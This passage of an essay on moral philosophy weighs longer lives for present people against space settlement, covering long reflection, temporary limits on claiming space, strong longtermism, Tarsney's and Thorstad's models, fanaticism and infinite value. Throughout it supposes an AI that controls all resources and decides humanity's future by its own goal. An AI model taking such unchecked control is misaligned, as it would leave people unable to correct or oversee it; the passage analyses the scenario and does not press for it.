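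Forethought doubts that many plausible views work this way. Most of the value in the universe probably lies with civilizations far beyond our reach. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, settlers from Earth would add so little that each further galaxy would count for about as much as the one before, as on the total view. A view avoids this only if its ceiling is fairly low and applies only to the difference that humanity makes.

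Such a view also needs a rule for combining good and bad things. Suppose it adds them up separately, with a ceiling on the good and an equally distant floor on the bad. Suppose also that one flourishing star system gets halfway to the ceiling, and one star system of suffering gets halfway to the floor. A civilization that filled every star system but one with happiness, and that one with suffering, would then lose half of what it could have achieved. An AI with this view would not need a large settlement, but it would go to great lengths to keep suffering out of it.

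If the view subtracts the bad from the good first, a million galaxies of suffering cancel a million galaxies of happiness. Adding one flourishing star system would then raise the future's value from no better than extinction to at least half the maximum. Forethought finds this strange, and concludes that most plausible views either match the total view at cosmic scale or imply that small amounts of suffering remove most of the future's value.

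### Where trade between views breaks down

Two groups can strike a good bargain even if only one of them has a limit on the resources it wants. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, most people want a familiar kind of utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority take the Milky Way, the minority take every other galaxy, and both get nearly all they want. The result resembles Bostrom's reserve, but the two groups reach it by exchange. Groups can also trade earlier resources for later ones, since some want resources soon to help people now alive and others do not mind waiting.

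The gains mostly disappear if, on both views, the value of resources is proportional to their quantity. In the example with 60 and 40 delegates, giving present people 60 percent of the universe would then be worth as much to each side as the lottery, and no other division would be better for both. This could easily happen, since rich people may want a thousand copies of themselves twice as much as five hundred, or may want to collect galaxies. Forethought estimates that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth without spending any of it, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6 percent. That is weak evidence about people a billion times richer, but it does not suggest that people soon run out of things they want for themselves.

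Threats could also spoil a bargain. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can demand resources from him by threatening to mistreat many of them. On views that give great weight to suffering, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the value of the future. An AI with no rivals could forbid such threats, but it might still face a similar problem in its own parliament, where the total-view delegates gain bargaining power from the possibility that everyone will die.

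Forethought lists concentrated power as another obstacle, since a small group in control may not include anyone with the correct moral view. If an AI controls all resources, its designers decide which theories get delegates, and a theory with no credence has nothing to trade. A majority could also ban something that only a minority values. For example, the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* mentions people who think a great future must remain recognizably human and others who think it must be radically different. The two groups might divide the universe, unless one could outlaw the other's plans everywhere.

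Trade can also fail if it happens too late. People who are not yet rich might accept a modest reserve that meets every need they can think of. Once they have it, any further wants may grow in proportion to resources, so that a small share no longer satisfies them. An AI that makes everyone rich and long-lived before negotiating over the galaxies may therefore find them much harder to satisfy.

### Extending lives first and deciding later

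Despite this drawback, waiting could suit both views. The AI could end ageing as soon as it safely can, delay settling space, and give people time to work out what the universe should be used for. Philosophers call a long period of this kind the long reflection. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, mentions it as one form of "viatopia", a state in which society can guide itself towards a near-best future without yet knowing what that is. In a viatopia, existential risk would be very low and many futures would still be possible.

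The table assumes that medicine has already lowered the yearly death rate to 1 in 1,400. The last column adds an existential risk of 0.1 percent a decade.

| Length of reflection | Present people who die meanwhile | Reachable galaxies lost | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 7% | one in 50 million | 1% |
| 1,000 years | 51% | one in 5 million | 10% |
| 10,000 years | 99.9% | one in 500,000 | 63% |

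On the total view, as Bostrom argued, the galaxies lost by waiting matter far less than the risk of a catastrophe during the wait. Whether to accept that risk depends on how much better the eventual decision would be. MacAskill gives an example in which humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving but would then achieve only 10 percent of what it could. Raising the 10 percent to 12.5 would do as much good as guaranteeing survival. By the same reasoning, a century of reflection that carried a 1 percent risk would make up for that risk if it raised the 10 percent to 10.1, but ten thousand years at the same yearly risk would have to raise it to 27.

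On the person-affecting view, a long reflection before life extension would be a disaster, because most people now alive would die before it ended. Once life extension is available, a long reflection takes little from present people unless they want distant stars for themselves. Someone who does want them has about an even chance of dying during a thousand-year reflection. The AI could give present people their share at the start and postpone only the decision about the rest.

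Thinking for longer may not bring agreement. Forethought expects many people to see the person they would become after ages of reflection as an alien whose advice they need not follow. It compares persuading them to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest. Even two convinced classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of minds to build. The people doing the reflecting would also have a stake in the result, because they could keep the galaxies if they concluded that possible people have no claim to be created.

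### Steps that the AI cannot take back

An AI that postpones the decision has to avoid actions that would effectively make it. The clearest example is killing people, and another is creating settlers. Once settlers exist, their welfare matters under the person-affecting view too, so an AI that founded one small colony as an experiment could not end it by letting the colonists die.

The AI could change a probe's instructions after launch, because messages travel faster than probes. A probe moving at 99 percent of the speed of light would take about 2,525,000 years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, and a message would take 2,500,000. The AI could therefore launch the probe now, deliberate for 25,000 years, and still send instructions that reached the probe before it arrived. If the probe moved at 80 percent of light speed, the AI would have 625,000 years. For a probe sent to the nearest star at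 99 percent of light speed, it would have only about 16 days.

The AI could send probes to distant galaxies while it was still reflecting on how to divide the resources, if the probes were built to wait for instructions. It would have to be sure that no probe would copy itself without permission and that nobody could forge the instructions. Whoever controlled the transmitter when the reflection ended would control nearly everything within reach, so people would have a motive to seize it.

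### Temporary limits on claiming space

Governments could also keep the choice open before any single AI takes control. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes temporary limits on claiming resources in space, though it presents them as ideas that still need close examination. States might ban the ownership of certain kinds or quantities of resources, or require approval from many countries before anyone uses them. The limits could take effect only when needed, for instance once AI begins to improve itself very rapidly, or once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's.

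Another proposal is to add a clause to new space laws and treaties that requires international agreement before anyone travels beyond the Solar System or claims anything there. The clause could instead allow such travel only for verified scientific purposes. Forethought thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now, because governments consider rapid expansion into space extremely unlikely in the next few decades. It expects that once governments take the possibility seriously, they may have only a few years to agree on rules, and that if they fail to, whoever seizes the resources first will probably keep them.

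Forethought also wants major laws to expire unless people renew them, perhaps every 20 years or after computers have done a set amount of work. The countries that founded Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. Forethought reports that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

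An expiry date could have the opposite effect with space. If a ban on settlement lapses because people cannot agree, settlement begins by default, and they cannot undo it at the next renewal. Designers who wanted a controlling AI to wait could ban settlement indefinitely and grant only permissions that expire, so that a failure to agree would leave distant galaxies untouched.

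## A sure benefit now against a small chance of a vast one

Suppose the AI has some spare factories. It can use them to make medicine that will certainly add a known number of years to the lives of present people, or to test the probes more thoroughly, which would raise the chance that settlement goes well by one in a billion. On the total view, a billionth of the value of a settled supercluster is far greater than the value of the medicine. But the tests will almost certainly make no difference, and then the people who needed the medicine will have died sooner without any benefit to settlement.

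### Strong longtermism

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the claim that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those with the best effects on the far future. Their main estimate is that there will be at least 10²⁴ future people, on average across possible futures. They suppose that $1 billion of careful spending on AI safety would lower existential risk by at least a thousandth of a percentage point. Each $100 would then do as much good as saving a trillion lives, while $100 spent on bednets against malaria saves about a fortieth of a life. Even with only 10¹⁴ future people, $100 spent on AI safety would do as much good as saving a hundred lives.

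Greaves and MacAskill add that when this much is at stake, people ought to choose the option with the best effects, unless it would break a serious moral constraint or demand too much of them. The case depends on whether anyone can predictably change the far future and whether the change would last.

### How long an effect has to last

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, tests this with a mathematical model that compares two ways of spending $1 million. The first is a programme that gives vitamin A to children in poor countries. It saves a life for about $3,000, so $1 million saves about 333 people. If each of them gains 30 healthy years, the total is about 10,000 years. The second is to reduce existential risk, for example through research on new pathogens.

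Tarsney deliberately chooses low figures for the second option. He assumes that if everyone on Earth worked only on humanity's survival for a thousand years, the chance of surviving that long would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 50 trillion.

Tarsney supposes that if humanity survives the thousand years, it then starts to settle space at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around each star. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, faster within the Milky Way than in the emptier space beyond it.

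Later events can cancel the benefit. If humanity survives this millennium but dies out in the next, the earlier rescue makes no difference from then on. It also stops mattering if another intelligent species would have taken humanity's place. Let *r* be the yearly rate of such events. The probability that none has happened by year *t* is e^(−*rt*), so the expected value of the spending is

*p* × ∫ (*E* + *S* × *n*(*t*)) × e^(−*rt*) d*t*.

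Here *p* is the increase in the chance of survival, *E* is the value of a year of civilization on Earth, *S* is the value of a year around one settled star, and *n*(*t*) is the number of settled stars. The rate *r* discounts later years just as Stern's allowance for extinction risk does.

The first three columns of the table give Tarsney's results. The last column applies his model to an AI that controls all resources and could extend the remaining lives of eight billion people from 40 years to 1,400, which would do about a billion times as much good as the vitamin programme. The column shows how much the AI would have to raise humanity's chance of survival to do as much good as extending those lives.

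| Yearly chance of cancellation | Value of reducing risk (vitamins = 1) | Time by which 99% of the value has arrived | Rise in the chance of survival that matches long lives for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.000001 | 540 years | even certainty is not enough |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 10,000 years | 6 percentage points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 100,000 years | 1 in 150,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 1 million years | 1 in 1.5 billion |
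| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 5.6 million years | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1 billion years | 1 in 20,000 trillion |

The two ways of spending $1 million are equally good when the yearly chance of cancellation is 0.000135, or about one in 7,400. Tarsney considers this rate rather high, but not unreasonably high, for a civilization that has already survived a thousand years. In the middle rows, dividing the rate by ten makes the future about ten thousand times as valuable, because the effect lasts ten times as long and humanity reaches a thousand times as many stars in that time.

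Without settlement, the vitamins are the better choice unless the rate is below about one in 83 million a year. Tarsney thinks the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth could by itself be higher than that. With higher estimates of what the money achieves and of the value of life in the Solar System, the cut-off rises to 0.6 percent a year.

Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about his own assumptions. He argues that it would be overconfident to put the chance of settlement below one in a thousand. He says the same about the chance that, if settlement happens, the cancellation rate is one in a million or lower. With both chances set at one in a thousand, reducing existential risk is about 47 times as good as the vitamins. He also includes a one-in-a-million chance that settlers build computers that run 10²⁵ happy people around each star, which raises the ratio to about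 160 billion.

But almost all of that value now comes from a future with a probability of one in a trillion, and the money has a one-in-50-trillion chance of helping to bring it about. One reviewer of the paper thought the probability of such computers, or of very fast probes, might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident but acknowledges that his result may depend on a willingness to act on minuscule probabilities.

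### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that longtermists often overestimate the value of reducing existential risk because they pay too little attention to risk in later centuries. In *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022), he starts from a model in which each century humanity survives is worth *v* and carries the same risk *R* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

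*v* × (1 − *R*)/*R*.

If someone removes all the risk in the present century and leaves later centuries unchanged, the value rises to *v*/*R*. The gain is exactly *v*, the value of one century. It doesn't depend on *R* because if the risk is high, humanity will probably die out soon after this century anyway, and if it is low, there was little danger to remove.

Ord puts the existential risk this century at one in six. If the risk stayed that high, humanity could expect to last only five more centuries. In Tarsney's model, the same risk would make the vitamins more than 20,000 times as good as spending to reduce existential risk, even with space settlement.

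Longtermists can reply that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to almost nothing and stay there. Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for this. The fall would have to be very large. Humanity would need an average risk below two in a million per century to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving for a billion years. In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he also objects to forecasting that the population will reach the largest size that resources could support, because people may choose to have few children.

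This last objection is much weaker for a controlling AI, which can create as many settlers as its goals require. The objection about later risk is still important, because although a controlling AI might end the time of perils by preventing wars and engineered diseases, it would have to stay reliable for millions of years.

### From small steps to tiny chances

Expected value can let a tiny chance of a vast benefit outweigh a certain one, as Baker pointed out. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard this is to avoid. They imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent, and the person accepts. The next ticket gives a hundred years with a probability of about 99.8 percent, which again seems much better. After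 50,000 exchanges, the ticket gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

The general argument has four steps.

1. Start with any benefit that is certain.
2. A large enough increase in the size of a benefit can always make up for a slight fall in its probability, so there is a better option that is slightly less likely to pay off.
3. Repeat this until the probability is as small as you like.
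4. If each option is better than the one before it, the last is better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory is timid, non-transitive or reckless. A timid theory implies that a slight extra risk is sometimes not worth taking, however large the reward, which contradicts the second step. A non-transitive theory contradicts the fourth step. A reckless theory implies the argument's conclusion that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some finite benefit is large enough to make the gamble better.

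*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defends essentially this conclusion, which it calls fanaticism. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria for certain or to fund research into a kind of computer that might, in the very distant future, run infinitely many happy minds. The research may have only one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of succeeding. Wilkinson's intuition is that the donor should save the person, but he argues that theories that agree with it have even worse implications.

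He also thinks people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. These mistakes are good reason to distrust the feeling that one in a billion is the same as zero, but they do not show that a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of a vast benefit should ever outweigh a life.

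### Wilkinson's further arguments

One of Wilkinson's arguments is about scale. Suppose a planner prefers saving a thousand people for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number, however large. But she prefers the same chance of saving some large enough number to saving one person for certain. If we multiply the numbers of lives in the second choice by a thousand, we get a version of the first, yet her preference is reversed. On the total view, saving a thousand times as many lives is a thousand times as good, so it is hard to see why scale alone should change her preference.

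She could avoid this inconsistency by refusing to give up even the smallest certain benefit. But then there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, where an astronomical benefit at the lower probability is no better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

Wilkinson's argument from Egyptology concerns events that the planner cannot affect. On the total view, the value of the world includes whatever happened in ancient Egypt, and nobody knows exactly how good life there was. Each of the planner's options therefore has some chance of bringing the world's total value up to a given level. The certain benefit makes the difference only if the value of everything else falls just short of that level. The gamble rarely pays off, but when it does, it can make up a much larger shortfall. If the planner is uncertain enough about the value of everything else, it is so unlikely to fall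 just short of any given level that the gamble is at least as likely as the certain benefit to reach each level, and more likely to reach some.

An option with this property is better by the principle of stochastic dominance, which few people would want to reject. So a planner who rejects fanaticism may have to choose the gamble merely because she is unsure about ancient Egypt. If she learned exactly what had happened there, she would prefer the certain benefit again, whatever the facts were. Wilkinson considers it absurd to choose an option that she already knows she would reject if she learned more. He calls this the Indology objection, and his example is the ancient Indus Valley rather than Egypt.

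The argument requires enormous uncertainty, probably far more than anyone has about the Bronze Age, and Wilkinson concedes that a planner may know enough about Egypt to avoid the problem. But he cites Tarsney's argument that uncertainty about how many planets are inhabited could be great enough, at least for gambles with at least a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Wilkinson answers more recent critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

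### Limiting value, or ignoring small chances

If there is a limit to how good an outcome can be, a tiny chance of even the best possible future is worth very little. Forethought objects to how such a ceiling combines good and bad lives and to where it applies. Beckstead and Thomas raise other objections about risk. If distant galaxies already contain enough happy people to bring the world near the ceiling, improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would hardly count as progress.

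A ceiling can also make people absurdly cautious. Suppose a coin toss will give someone either 10¹⁰ years of happiness or an hour of misery. She can increase the happiness to 10⁸⁰ years by adding one second to the misery. If 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the ceiling, the ceiling implies that she should refuse.

Even a ceiling on value does not rule out all long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose records show a long and happy history, though its historians cannot be certain that earlier generations didn't hide a terrible past. If the records are accurate, the world is already so near the ceiling that helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. It may therefore be better to choose a plan that helps only a few people, and only if the past was terrible.

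Another response is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. But almost any outcome is improbable if it is described precisely enough. An even chance of ten happy years includes countless slightly different lives, each extremely unlikely, so the AI might ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a more careful rule, which is to rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore a small share of the probability at each end, except to break ties. Under this rule, creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one such life with a probability just above it.

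This rule also fails to protect present people in some cases. If settlement already has an even chance of succeeding, raising that chance by one in a trillion changes the middle of the range of outcomes, which the rule still counts, so the AI would still withhold the medicine.

To prevent this, designers could tell the AI to ignore any action that changes the chance of success by less than a set amount. But a million small precautions might each remove a millionth of the danger. An AI that considered them one at a time would take none of them and leave all the danger in place.

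According to a forum *Summary* of Tarsney's paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, planners may have incomplete preferences that permit them to choose either the gamble or the certain benefit. Designers who want to protect present people could then tell the AI to choose the certain benefit whenever its theory allows either.

### When the planner is a controlling AI

Tarsney distinguishes two reasons people might be unable to improve the far future. They might lack the power, or they might have it but not know which actions would help. He thinks ignorance is a much more serious problem. Someone who knew the exact chances of every action's possible results could write a book of instructions for world leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. A controlling AI would not know that much, but it would forecast better than people do and would not need to persuade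 anyone.

If the AI stays in control and keeps its goal, it can also correct mistakes as they appear, so it would not have to predict a million years in advance. Those corrections could greatly reduce the rate at which its effects are cancelled, and in Tarsney's model even a tenfold reduction can make the future thousands of times as valuable.

Even an AI that controls all resources could not influence some events, such as the arrival of aliens who would settle this part of the universe if humanity died out. Plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilizations arise differ by a factor of more than 10²⁰⁰, according to a study that Tarsney cites.

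A civilization can also last without staying good. Tarsney worries that a large interstellar society might drift between good and bad conditions, so that ensuring its existence would be worth little on average, though he doubts that the good and the bad would balance so exactly. An AI with a fixed goal could prevent the drift, keeping conditions either good or bad.

An AI this powerful could often change the chance of a good future by a large amount. If its effects have a one-in-10,000 chance of being cancelled each year, raising the chance of a good future by one percentage point is worth about 1,500 times as much, on the total view, as extending everyone's life to 1,400 years. Taking a one percent chance seriously does not require fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill likewise suggest that the probabilities in their argument may not be small enough for objections to fanaticism to apply.

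The problem returns once the AI has taken all the large precautions. There will probably always be another precaution that improves the odds by one in a trillion, and if the cancellation rate is one in a million, an improvement half that size already outweighs long lives for everyone. Better forecasting does not help, because the AI may be right that the chance is one in a trillion. It may even make the problem worse, since a more intelligent AI will think of more remote possibilities.

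People sometimes defend expected value by pointing out that gains and losses average out over many choices. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once and make too few choices for that. Wilkinson replies that in moral matters we should consider everyone's choices together. A controlling AI might make enough choices by itself, but the gains and losses would average out only if the gambles were largely independent. Tests on a trillion separate probes may be independent, but a trillion bets on the same unlikely theory of physics would all win or lose together.

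### Infinite value

Fanaticism could also lead the AI to abandon ordinary settlement. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who accepts it should prefer any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, to any certain finite benefit. Fanaticism implies that some large enough finite benefit at that probability is better than the certain one, and an infinite benefit at the same probability is at least as good as the large finite one. So the AI might take resources from settlers as well as present people, and spend them all on looking for a way to make life continue for ever.

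Infinite expected values are also hard to compare. The St Petersburg gamble gives a one-half chance of winning 2 units of value, a one-quarter chance of winning 4, a one-eighth chance of winning 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. The Petrograd gamble always gives one unit more, so it is clearly better, but its expected value is also infinite. The St Petersburg gamble is also better than every prize it could give, so anyone who wins a prize should want to trade it for another try.

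If the universe already contains infinitely many happy people, its total welfare is infinite, and neither extending lives nor settling galaxies increases that total. If it also contains infinitely many miserable people, the total may be undefined. Suppose each happy life counts as +1 and each miserable life as −1. Counting one of each in turn keeps the total near zero, but counting two happy lives for every miserable one makes it grow forever, even though the people are the same.

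Philosophers have proposed several repairs, each of which solves only part of the problem.

- **Counting only differences.** The AI ignores everything it cannot change and adds up the effects of its own actions. Extending lives and settling galaxies then matter again, but the method gives no answer when the effects themselves are infinite.
- **Expanding regions.** The AI compares the total welfare within a sphere around some point and lets the sphere grow. One plan is better if it stays ahead from some size onwards, much as the overtaking criterion compares savings plans over time. But if an infinite population of happy people moved farther apart, each sphere would contain fewer of them, so the world would count as worse although nobody was less happy.
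- **Larger number systems.** Mathematicians have constructed numbers in which infinity plus one is greater than infinity, so the Petrograd gamble can come out one unit ahead. The construction involves arbitrary choices, and these can affect which of two plans ranks higher.
- **Comparing person by person.** When the same people exist under two plans, one plan is better if it is better for some and worse for none. This is hard to dispute, but it cannot rank a plan that helps present people against one that creates settlers.

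Even in an infinite universe, an AI that controls all resources could choose sensibly between long lives for present people and space settlement if it counted only the differences between its options' outcomes. It would need another rule for the small chance that its own actions have infinite effects. One such rule is a ceiling on the total value an outcome can have, but the AI might then refuse 10⁸⁰ years of happiness to avoid one more second of misery.
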